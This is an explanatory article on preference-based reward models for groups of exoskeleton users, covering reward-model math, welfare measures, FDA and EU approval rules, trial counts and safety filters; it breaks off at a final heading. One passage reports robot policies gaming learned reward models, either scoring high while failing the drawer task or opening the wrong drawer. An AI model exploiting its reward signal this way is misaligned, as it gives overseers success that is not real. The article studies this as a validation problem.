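# Shared reward models for groups of robot users

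## One model, a few models, or one for every user

In preference-based robot learning, a robot learns how to behave from people's judgements of its behaviour rather than from a formula an engineer writes by hand. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't put it into numbers, such as walking assistance. A hip exoskeleton is a motorised frame, worn on the waist and thighs, that pushes the legs in time with the stride. Some wearers want it to help them walk faster, while others care most about not stumbling or about getting home less tired.

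A company that sells a wearable robot to thousands of people can learn one model of good assistance from everyone's feedback, a separate model for each wearer, or a few models, each for a group of wearers with similar preferences. A few shared models might fit wearers nearly as well as personal ones with much less data and testing, depending on how wearers differ.

They do differ, at least in the laboratory. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, put 11 healthy people on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton and gave them a thumbstick. With it they could adjust four timings, which fix when in the stride the motors push hardest and when they change direction. People took about 11 minutes to settle on a favourite, and the favourites lay up to 22.5% of a stride apart. Walking with the preferred setting cost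 16.6% less energy than walking with the motors idle. But when the researchers then shifted any one timing by up to 8% of a stride, the energy cost did not change significantly, so saving effort can't be all that people were tuning for. Schäfer and colleagues suspect comfort. (A duller reading is that some people just stopped somewhere on a plateau. Against it, they cite an earlier study in which wearers of an ankle exoskeleton reliably found their way back to the same setting without seeing the numbers.)

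### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a learned function that scores robot behaviour by how much a user or group would like it. At each instant, it takes in the state of the device and the action of its motors and returns a number. Users label short stretches of behaviour, called segments, as good or bad, but never supply the numbers themselves.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use segments of 50 time steps. Their reward model gives each step a score r, and the average of those scores is the segment's score R:

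R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

The logistic function then turns R into a probability p that the user will call the segment good:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))

A segment score of zero gives a probability p of one half, and large positive or negative scores push p towards 1 or 0, respectively. For each label, the penalty is −ln p if the user said "good" and −ln(1 − p) if the user said "bad". Training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of these penalties over all labels.

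A four-step segment might have scores of 1.2, 0.8, −0.4 and 0.4, where the negative score might come from a wobble as the heel lands. The average is 0.5, so p is 0.62. If the wearer calls the segment good, the penalty is 0.47 and training raises the scores a little. If the wearer calls it bad, the penalty is 0.97 and training lowers the scores by more, because the model had given "good" the higher probability.

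The label doesn't show which step was at fault, so the model can learn that the wobble matters only from many segments, some with the wobble and some without. Averaging also dilutes rare events. If 49 steps score 0.5 each and the fiftieth is a stumble that scores −10, the segment still averages 0.29, and the model still predicts a "good" with probability 0.57. To match a wearer who rejects nearly every segment containing a stumble, the model would have to learn a score of about −125 for that step.

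Many systems use comparisons instead of good/bad labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models learn from people who disagree, describes the usual method. A person picks the better of two outputs, and the logistic function converts the difference between the outputs' scores into the probability of that choice. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this probability, so the scores have no fixed zero point. With good/bad labels, zero is the border between what a user accepts and what the user rejects.

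### The reward model is not what moves the robot

A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions. Kim and colleagues score every step of recorded motion with the finished reward model, then train the policy to choose actions that earn high scores. After that, the device needs only the policy. Other robots plan as they move, sampling many possible motions at each step and favouring those the reward model scores highest. These robots need the reward model on board as part of the policy.

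A reward model can predict labels well and still lead to bad motion. People easily confuse accurate prediction with good motion, which matters for validation, the testing and analysis that show a policy is fit for use before it is approved. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested this on simulated robots that plan. Its reward models agreed with people or scripted labellers on 75 to 97% of the labels held back from training, yet true performance fell by up to 76% as the planner searched harder for high scores. In one task the robot had to open a drawer, and the researchers themselves supplied the labels by judging pairs of clips blind. Under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, though the planner's starting policy opened it every time. A search for the highest score also finds motions that the model overrates, and a test on ordinary segments contains few of them.

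In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to spot. They trained a policy to open a particular drawer, using a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. On a physical arm, that error rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. The reward model could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one, but it had looked accurate because most failures in the test were such poor attempts that any scorer would rate them low.

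Neither experiment involved users with different tastes, and a policy that learns from a fixed set of recorded motion, as in Kim and colleagues' method, should be less likely to produce motion that no label covers. Still, a reward model's good properties do not necessarily carry over to the policy, as Halpern and colleagues also argue for language models. The maker therefore has to validate each policy on the motion it produces, so much of the cost depends on the number of policies, especially where approval rules require clinical evidence.

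### Population, group and individual models

A population model is one reward model that the maker trains on all users' feedback together. An individual model learns from a single user. A group model serves users with similar preferences, and K stands for the number of groups, hence also of reward models and policies. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 30 users label 50 segments each, 1,500 labels in all. Here is how the three regimes would divide them, with K set to 3 and groups of equal size:

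| Regime | Labels behind each reward model | Whose preferences it can fit | Policies to validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,500 | Those that most users share | 1 |
| Group (K = 3) | 500 | Those that members of a group share | 3 |
| Individual | 50 | One user's, if 50 labels are enough | 30 |

The population model has plenty of data, but it gives every user the same score for a segment. If seven of ten users call a segment good and three call it bad, the penalty is smallest when p is 0.7, which means a score of 0.85 for all ten, including the three who disliked it. If the split is five to five, the best score is zero, the same as for a segment that every user finds borderline. More labels of the same kind won't help the model distinguish these two cases. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of social robots in *Responsible Personalisation*: systems that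 learn from population data often assume an "average" user and can fail people who are far from it.

Individual models avoid this problem and can work on real exoskeletons. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton to one wearer at a time. In each of 20 rounds, the wearer tried two settings and said which felt better. The method then identified the preferred settings with 90.7% accuracy in validation. However, it only had to learn six numbers that shape a ready-made torque curve. A neural network that chooses every motor command has thousands of parameters or more, and wearers can do only so many trials before they tire. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, a survey by the same group (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists tuning with few trials and tuning complex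 networks for difficult terrain among the field's open challenges.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper on language models, describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Training one model on users with different preferences causes bias, an error that remains however many labels are collected. Training separate models causes variance, because each model is based on few labels and another handful from the same person might have produced a noticeably different model. Park and colleagues recommend clustering users when there is too little data for individual models. They also propose using everyone's feedback to train a shared description of behaviour, so that only a short list of weights has to be learned for each user. This requires fewer labels, but it doesn't reduce the number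 of policies if each user's reward is then used to train a separate one.

In *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026) distinguish global, group and individual personalisation in social robots, and report that researchers have studied the first two extensively. Designers of social robots commonly group people by profile data such as age, language or the purpose of the robot. An exoskeleton maker could do the same, but two 75-year-olds with the same diagnosis may want opposite things from the device. The alternative is to form groups from the labels, as Kim and colleagues do with Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), which sorts users while it learns what each group likes.

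### Three measures of how a population fares

To compare one policy with several, a maker needs a way to combine the satisfaction of different people. Kim and colleagues report three measures. Utilitarian welfare is the mean satisfaction of all users. Egalitarian welfare is the mean among the worst-off users, which they define as the bottom 30%. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n users' satisfaction.

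An example with five imaginary exoskeleton users shows how these can conflict. Each user divides a weight of 1 among speed, stability and saved effort, and their satisfaction with a policy is the weighted sum of its scores on those qualities. Kim and colleagues build their scripted users, which are programs that stand in for people, in the same way. A quick policy scores 1.0 for speed, 0.1 for stability and 0.5 for saved effort, while a steady policy scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. With only five users, the worst-off are the two with the lowest satisfaction.

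| User | Weights (speed, stability, effort) | Quick policy for all | Steady policy for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| **Utilitarian** | | 0.588 | 0.538 |
| **Egalitarian** | | 0.295 | 0.515 |
| **Nash** | | 0.524 | 0.537 |

Replacing the quick policy with the steady one lowers utilitarian welfare because A, B and C together lose more than D and E gain. It raises Nash and egalitarian welfare because D and E started with very little. These two measures can also rank policies differently. A policy that gave every user 0.52 would have higher egalitarian welfare than the steady policy but lower Nash welfare.

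The same tension appears in more complex simulations. In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), algorithms used pairwise choices to learn which option to pick for several users at once. Those that aimed for the highest mean across users achieved it, but the worst-off user fared worse and Nash welfare was lower than with algorithms that aimed for high Nash welfare.

Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, set out the formula that connects these measures, the p-mean. For satisfactions u₁ to u_n it is

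M_p = ((u₁^p + … + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the utilitarian mean. As p approaches zero, it becomes Nash welfare, which goes back to John Nash's work on bargaining, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off user. Kim and colleagues' egalitarian measure is less extreme than that limit, since it averages over nine of their 30 users. Nash welfare requires non-negative scores, and a single zero makes the whole product zero, however satisfied the other users are.

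This arithmetic means little unless one person's 0.6 is comparable with another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) makes the choice of welfare measure depend on whether scores are comparable in this way. Suppose user E had reported on a scale twice as long, so that 0.23 became 0.46 and 0.58 became 1.16. The steady policy would then have the higher utilitarian welfare, 0.654 to 0.634, though nobody's preferences had changed. The Nash ranking would stay the same, because doubling one user's scores doubles both products.

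If the maker validates two policies instead of one, A, B and C can keep the quick policy while D and E get a cautious one with marks of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives D 0.68 and E 0.79. Utilitarian welfare rises to 0.764, egalitarian to 0.700 and Nash to 0.762, all higher than under either single policy. These gains are the attraction of grouping, but they assume that the maker knows every user's weights and puts every user in the right group. A real maker has to infer both from a few dozen labels per person, some of them mistaken.

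## How safety approval limits the number of robot policies

Having few policies is an advantage only if each one costs a lot to approve. That would be the case if each distinct learned policy needs its own validation and validation is expensive. A maker could then afford a handful of policies but not thousands, whatever users would prefer.

Kim and colleagues rely on this argument, citing the American rule for medical exoskeletons, and let the maker set K according to how strict the regulator is. Ivanov and Ben-Porat, who study how to serve many users with a fixed number of policies, start from the same premise. Validation certainly costs money, but it is less clear how steeply the cost rises with the number of policies, because regulators approve devices and their uses rather than counting policies.

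### The American rule for powered exoskeletons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by how much regulatory control they need. FDA's *Classification of the Powered Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (2015) put powered leg exoskeletons in the middle class, Class II, under 21 CFR 890.3480. The rule covers prescription devices that patients wear over paralysed or weakened limbs for medical purposes, so it would not cover a motorised hip belt for healthy hikers. Before selling a new device of this type, the maker must notify the FDA and show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

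The maker must also meet "special controls", which are requirements specific to this type of device. It must verify that the software meets its specification, validate that it serves its purpose, and carry out a hazard analysis of how it could hurt someone. Bench tests must include simulated use under worst-case conditions and after durability testing. Clinical testing must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective under the proposed conditions of use, including the level of supervision and the obstacles and terrain that wearers will meet.

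The rule covers devices with several programs. The maker has to give instructions for "all available programs" and all modes, and explain how to program the device. A short menu is therefore familiar in a regulated product (Tesla's driving profiles are a similar menu for cars). But the rule doesn't specify whether each program needs its own clinical study. The case for separate studies is an inference: two policies trained on different rewards can produce different torques in the same situation, so a safe record with one is weak evidence about the other. This argument is convincing for two neural networks, but less so for two settings of one torque curve.

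In December 2023 the FDA cleared the Atalante X, a self-balancing leg exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft, and the clearance gives an idea of how much clinical evidence has been enough. Innolitics' *Atalante X*, an entry in an online database of FDA decisions, lists two studies with 21 spinal-cord patients and records of routine use by 481 patients, 40 of whom had spinal cord injuries and did 560 sessions. There were 24 adverse events, mostly minor skin lesions, none serious. An earlier Atalante was already on the market for stroke patients, and the new submission added people with spinal cord injuries, so much of the clinical evidence concerned a new kind of patient rather than a new policy.

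### European rules on learned behaviour

European law deals with learning machines more directly. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. A powered exoskeleton for warehouse work fits its definition of machinery, while medical exoskeletons come mainly under the rules for medical devices.

A manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine changes its own behaviour after sale. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

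The EU keeps a special list, with its own assessment procedures, that includes systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Products are listed only if they have a serious inherent risk and some further problem, such as missing technical standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment. A maker could argue that policies like Kim and colleagues', which stop learning before anyone uses them, are not self-evolving. A device that keeps adapting to its wearer would clearly be covered if the adapting part has a safety function. The wording leaves room for dispute, but on this reading the law favours a small set of fixed policies.

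Another provision favours better fit by requiring makers to reduce operators' discomfort and fatigue to the minimum possible, allowing for differences in size, strength and stamina. A single policy tuned to an average wearer may do poorly on this requirement.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets further duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 43*, a substantial modification of such a system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, *Recital 128* says that changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

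Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal summary, names medical devices among those products. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add comparable requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out.

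The amendment also clarifies what a "safety component" is. AI that serves only user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience has no safety function, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. An exoskeleton policy tuned for comfort is therefore probably still subject to the high-risk duties, because a badly timed push at the hip can trip the wearer.

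### How many trials show that a policy is safe

Suppose a regulator wanted proof that a policy makes its wearer fall on fewer than 1 in 1,000 walks. (The exoskeleton rule sets no such figure. It is a convenient one for working out the cost.) If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no fall in n independent walks would be 0.999^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

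0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

So one policy needs 2,995 walks without a fall.

With more policies there are more chances to approve a bad one. If thirty policies all had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, each would have a 5% chance of passing this test, and the chance that at least one passed would be 79%. To hold the overall risk of error to 5%, testers can divide it equally among the K policies. Each then needs

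n = ln(0.05 / K) / ln 0.999

walks, rounded up. The last column of the table shows how likely all the policies are to pass if they are ten times safer than required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Policies | Walks for each | Walks in all | Chance that all pass if each fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 3 | 4,093 | 12,279 | 29% |
| 5 | 4,603 | 23,015 | 10% |
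| 30 | 6,394 | 191,820 | about 5 in a billion |

At two minutes a walk, testing one policy takes 100 hours of walking, five take 767 and thirty take 6,394, which is about three years of 40-hour weeks. Even policies this safe would cause about 19 falls in the 191,820 walks needed to test thirty (last column), so a test that allows no falls would almost certainly reject at least one of them. The maker would have to plan for a test that tolerates some falls, which requires more walks. For a single policy, allowing one fall raises the number of walks from 2,995 to about 4,740.

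The walks also have to be independent, so a hundred walks by one person can't be counted as a hundred separate trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that robot trials can be correlated when they share a setup or operator, or run continuously. A standard rough correction multiplies the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 walks per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, so testing one policy takes about 17,800 walks.

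The table may overstate the burden for two reasons. One is that its figures are based on joint confidence in all the policies. The FDA doesn't require that across thirty exoskeletons from thirty companies, and a maker could ask why thirty policies in one product should be different. With separate 95% confidence for each, thirty policies need 89,850 walks, which is less than half the number needed for joint confidence but still thirty times the number for one policy.

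A regulator might instead care only about the average failure rate across all users. Then 2,995 walks are enough in total, however many policies there are, provided that the walks are a fair sample of users and their policies. With thirty policies, this comes to about 100 walks each. But one policy could fail on 3% of walks while the other twenty-nine never failed, and the average would still be 1 in 1,000. Using the average applies the utilitarian measure of welfare to safety. Testing each policy separately protects the worst-off group, and most of the extra walks are needed for that protection.

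Actual approvals involve far fewer trials. If none of the 560 spinal-cord sessions with the Atalante X had a serious adverse event, and the sessions were independent, they rule out a rate above about 1 in 190 with 95% confidence. The FDA accepted this amount of evidence together with bench tests and a comparison with earlier devices. Establishing a low failure rate by observation alone would take the full walk counts, and no exoskeleton maker is likely to run that many walks even for one policy.

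### Tests that policies can share

Much of the evidence for an exoskeleton has nothing to do with its policy. The FDA's rule doesn't divide its requirements in this way, but a sensible division would look something like this:

| Requirement | Can one test serve all policies? |
|---|---|
| Skin-safe materials, resistance to water and flame | Yes |
| Electrical, thermal and battery safety | Mostly, if the test uses the policy that works the motors hardest |
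| Mechanical strength and durability | Mostly, with the highest loads any policy can produce |
| Manual override | Yes, if it works independently of the policy |
| Software verification and hazard analysis | The common code once, each learned policy separately |
| Simulated use in worst-case conditions | No, since the worst case may differ between policies |
| Clinical testing | Partly: fit and skin injuries can be pooled, falls and benefit less so |
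| Training and instructions | Mostly, with an added part for each program |

Total cost is then a fixed part F for the shared tests plus a part v for each policy:

C = F + K × v

If testing one policy costs 1 unit and the shared tests cost 10, certifying a device costs 11 units with one policy, 15 with five and 40 with thirty. Five policies therefore cost 36% more than one, and thirty cost 3.6 times as much as one. If the shared tests cost only 1 unit, the totals are 2, 6 and 31, and thirty policies cost more than fifteen times as much as one. Certification costs are a strong reason to limit the number of policies in the second case and a rather weak one in the first, at least for a maker with thirty users. For a maker with ten thousand users, individual policies are too expensive in both cases.

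In practice, v rises slowly with K if the regulator wants joint confidence, and falls if testers can reuse their equipment and test plans. A maker could also test the policies that differ most from each other and argue that the ones in between are safe, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

### How many trials show that a policy works

A policy also has to be effective, and failures at tasks are common enough to compare policies directly. Robot researchers have recently become much stricter about how many trials such comparisons need. According to *Physical AI*, a policy that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, the lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robots, ran each policy 10 times per task. Near a success rate of 50%, this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage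 points either way, so the paper treats its results for single tasks as rough indications and recommends at least 100 runs for finer comparisons. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, also arrives at about 100 physical runs per reported success rate, which narrows the uncertainty to 10 points.

Telling two policies apart takes more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

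Suppose that a walk succeeds if the wearer calls it good, and that wearers in a group would call 70% of walks good with the group's own policy and 60% with the population policy. Showing this difference takes 712 walks per group, half with each policy. Three groups need 2,136 walks, which the maker can spread over many wearers. The maker could test a group policy in a clinical study of ordinary size, such as 20 people doing 36 walks each. Thirty individual policies need 21,360 walks, and each wearer would have to do all 712 walks for their own policy, because nobody else's opinion counts for it.

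Several methods reduce these numbers. With a sequential test, researchers check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without raising the risk of error. *Physical AI* describes one that compares policies in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than other equally reliable methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores more detailed than pass or fail, so each trial yields more information.

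Simulation can also replace some physical trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tries to get valid bounds on real performance from a few physical trials and many simulated ones. In one such method, testers run some situations both on the robot and in the simulator, measure the average gap between the results, and use it to correct the average of many further simulated runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports savings of up to a quarter of the physical trials when real and simulated results are closely correlated, and none when the correlation is near zero. For an exoskeleton, the simulator would have to predict how a person reacts to being pushed and whether they like it, which seems harder than predicting whether a robot hand drops a cup.

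All of this lowers v, the price of each additional policy. A low enough v would make a long list of policies affordable, but reductions of a quarter or a third won't bring the cost of thirty policies down to that of five.

### Approving something other than a list

The main objection to the certification argument is that a regulator can approve many policies at once. It can approve a range of settings, an algorithm that adapts within limits, or a separate safety layer that applies to every policy.

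Ranges of settings are already common. The exoskeleton rule calls for instructions for programming the device, and in their experiments Schäfer and colleagues personalised assistance with only four numbers, and Liu and colleagues with six. If each of six settings has a lower and an upper limit, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of extremes. A maker can test all 64 once and then let any number of wearers choose their own settings within those limits. This works if danger grows towards the limits, as it plausibly does with the strength of a push. That is less certain for timing, where a bad combination could lie in the middle. This method doesn't transfer to a neural network with thousands of parameters, because even 1,000 parameters would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to test.

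A more ambitious alternative is to approve one algorithm that adapts to each user. Automated insulin pumps work this way. One approved algorithm adjusts the dose to each wearer's glucose readings, and nobody validates a separate policy for each wearer. The FDA also has a route for software that changes after approval. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can include a plan in its first application that describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and validate them, and what effect they will have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each.

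A predetermined change control plan need not treat all users alike. Healthcare Dive reported that, under the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance, makers should state whether changes will be the same on every device or vary by clinic or patient. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) likewise says a plan may cover patient-specific adaptation, so long as the device keeps its intended use. For automatic updates, Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that the maker should define the range within which the software may change. This resembles the European exception for changes that the original assessment covered. In principle, a maker could get approval for the procedure that turns a wearer's labels into a policy without ever submitting the policies themselves.

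To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of wearers would receive an unsafe policy, the maker could apply the procedure to 59 randomly chosen wearers, test each of the 59 policies, and find none unsafe. At 2,995 walks per policy, this takes 176,705 walks, slightly fewer than the joint test of thirty policies and almost eight times as many as the test of five. The result covers every future wearer from the same population, whereas a list of thirty individual policies covers thirty people. For a large market, approving the procedure therefore takes much less testing than approving each individual policy. Approving five group policies takes even less, and under the procedure up to one wearer in twenty could still have an unsafe policy.

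A safety layer avoids most of that work. One common design, the run-time safety filter, sits between the policy and the motors. At every instant, the policy proposes a torque u, and the filter uses a model of the device and its wearer to predict what would follow. If the predicted state is in S, the set of states from which the device can still prevent harm, the torque goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest torque u′ that is safe:

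choose u′ to minimise (u′ − u)², subject to the next state being in S

Some devices that the FDA has cleared have simpler safety layers that don't depend on how the device chooses its steps. Patients must use the Atalante X with a safety rail. The Indego, an older exoskeleton that the Atalante X was compared with for its clearance, detects a fall as it happens and adjusts its position to reduce the risk of injury.

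A layer can cut the number of trials dramatically, because it splits one rare failure into two more common ones. Suppose a policy proposes something dangerous on fewer than 1 in 50 walks, and the layer misses fewer than 1 in 20 of these proposals. Falls then happen on fewer than 1 in 1,000 walks. With the same joint confidence of 95%, and if no dangerous proposals or misses occur in the tests, the numbers are:

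| Policies | Walks to test each policy | Tests of the shared layer | Tests in all | Walks in all without a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 72 | 255 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 237 | 94 | 1,279 | 23,015 |
| 30 | 319 | 126 | 9,696 | 191,820 |

Thirty policies behind a safety filter need fewer than half as many tests as five without one. If the filter's guarantee holds whatever the policy proposes, the policies need no safety trials of their own, and safety is no longer a reason to keep the number of policies, K, small.

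### Where a short list still helps

That guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the wearer. Engineers can model a robot arm on a factory floor quite precisely, but a person recovering from a stroke may unexpectedly stiffen, hesitate or grab a handrail. The calculation above also assumes that the layer misses the same share of dangerous proposals from every policy. If one policy makes a kind of mistake that the tests didn't include, the layer may miss most of those mistakes. Checking for this requires testing the layer with each policy, so the amount of testing again grows with the number of policies.

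A change control plan doesn't remove this work either. The maker avoids new submissions but still has to validate each change by a method set out in the plan. For an update to software that warns of a patient's decline, this can mean running the new version on stored recordings. But a new walking policy changes the motion, so the maker can't use recordings of the old motion to find out how a wearer will respond, and some of the trials have to be done with people.

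The FDA's rule also requires more than safety: somebody has to show that each policy helps the people it is for. A filter can make a bad policy harmless by overriding it, but the wearer then carries a heavy machine that does little. If the filter kept switching the motors off, the wearer would lose the energy saving that Schäfer and colleagues measured. Benefit is easier to show for insulin pumps, because everyone's glucose should stay within a similar range and the pump measures it continuously. Exoskeleton wearers disagree about the goal, and the device has no sensor for comfort.

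The certification argument is therefore strongest for learned policies that control the whole motion, on devices where no separate layer can guarantee safety or where benefit must be demonstrated in people. It is weak for devices with a few bounded settings, including the exoskeletons on which personalisation has worked so far.

Kim and colleagues assume that fewer policies will save on validation. They do not measure the saving, and their experiments use simulated robots, which need no approval. They also do not cite any robot that a regulator has approved with group policies learned from users' labels. The ratio of v to F on a real device would settle how much K matters. A maker could find it by recording how much validating a second policy added to the cost of validating the first.

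## Collecting feedback when each user gives little

A maker needs users' answers to train its policies, and users tire quickly. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 questions, even though only the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it gave notifications could be adjusted. The researchers ended the session after 30 minutes to spare people extreme fatigue, by which time they had answered about 41. A questionnaire about the same settings took about four minutes, and spoken or written comments took about six. These quicker methods work when people can name what they want changed. Nobody can fill in a questionnaire about thousands of network parameters, so a maker who trains a neural network still depends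 largely on users' judgements of the robot's behaviour.

### What an answer is worth and what it costs

A bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. The table shows the maximum number of bits each kind of answer can provide.

| Answer | Segments to watch | Most it can carry | Per segment watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad label | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choice between two | 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
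| Rating on a six-point scale | 1 | 2.6 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 4.6 bits | 1.1 bits |

Comparisons seem poorly suited to users who give little feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue that a comparison can't show that both segments are bad. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find them easier than absolute scores. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor had eight people rate 115 clips of one simulated robot, 159 of another, or both, in sessions of about an hour. The participants put the workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they chose their own rating scales, with 4 to 12 classes, so one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 8. Good/bad labels reduce this problem, though some people are still stricter than others.

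A demonstration, in which the user guides the robot by hand, gives far more information than an answer to a preference question because it shows what the user wants at every moment. Giving one is also hard work. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 points on a standard workload survey, while a separate group of 12 who guided a robot arm rated it at 31.7. And someone with weak legs can't demonstrate the walk they want from an exoskeleton.

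*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found that how useful a good/bad label is depends on when the user gives it. In virtual reality, 44 participants sorted crates beside a robot and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether it kept its distance. One group answered when the system prompted them, and the other whenever they liked. Prompted users gave an average of 9.2 labels each, 93% of them positive. The others gave an average of 5.2, 78% of them positive, but their labels matched much more closely how safe they said they had felt.

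The arithmetic of information points the same way. A label that is positive 93% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits, and one that is positive 78% of the time carries up to 0.76. The prompted group therefore supplied about 3.4 bits per person and the other group about 4.0, with little more than half as many labels. (The prompts came just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged thumbs-up.)

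### Why answers must stay linked to people

Suppose a maker asks 100 users whether a quick or a steady walk is better, and 50 choose each. The users may have no preference and have picked at random, in which case one policy is enough. Or 50 may always want the quick walk and 50 the steady one, in which case the maker needs two policies. If the maker asked each user only once and kept no names, it can't tell which is true. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference, but not whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

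Asking the same person twice does reveal it. Count a vote for the quick walk as +1 and a vote for the steady one as −1, let m be a person's average answer over many repeats, and let τ be the variance of m across people. Then

(how often two different people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2

In the indifferent population both rates are 50%, so τ is 0. With two firm camps, different people still disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 1. If people in each camp choose their favourite only 80% of the time, they contradict themselves on 32% of repeats. The gap is then 18 points and τ is 0.36.

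People remember their answers, though, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A maker can avoid this by asking one person about two different situations, as long as tastes carry over from one to the other:

| | Nobody has a preference | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the quick walk on the flat | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the quick walk on a slope | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the quick walk both times | 25% | 50% |
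| Choose the steady walk both times | 25% | 50% |
| Switch | 50% | 0% |

Anonymous data contain only the first two rows. The other three need nothing more than a user number beside each answer.

A "no preference" button is needed to distinguish people whose preference wavers from people who have none, because neither repeated answers nor user numbers can do so. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested rules for deciding whether to average out disagreement, personalise, or ask more questions. With only anonymous choices, the rule did little better than chance. It made all three decisions reliably only when it had repeated answers and users could abstain.

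Not recording which user made each comparison also hurts a maker who wants a single policy. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that nobody can learn users' average reward from anonymous comparisons, and that common training methods instead follow the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win. Suppose six of ten users score the quick walk 2 points above the steady one, and the other four score it 5 points below. The steady walk is ahead by 0.8 points on average. But under the logistic function the quick walk wins 53% of comparisons, because each answer counts once, however strongly the user prefers one walk.

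### When anonymous answers are enough

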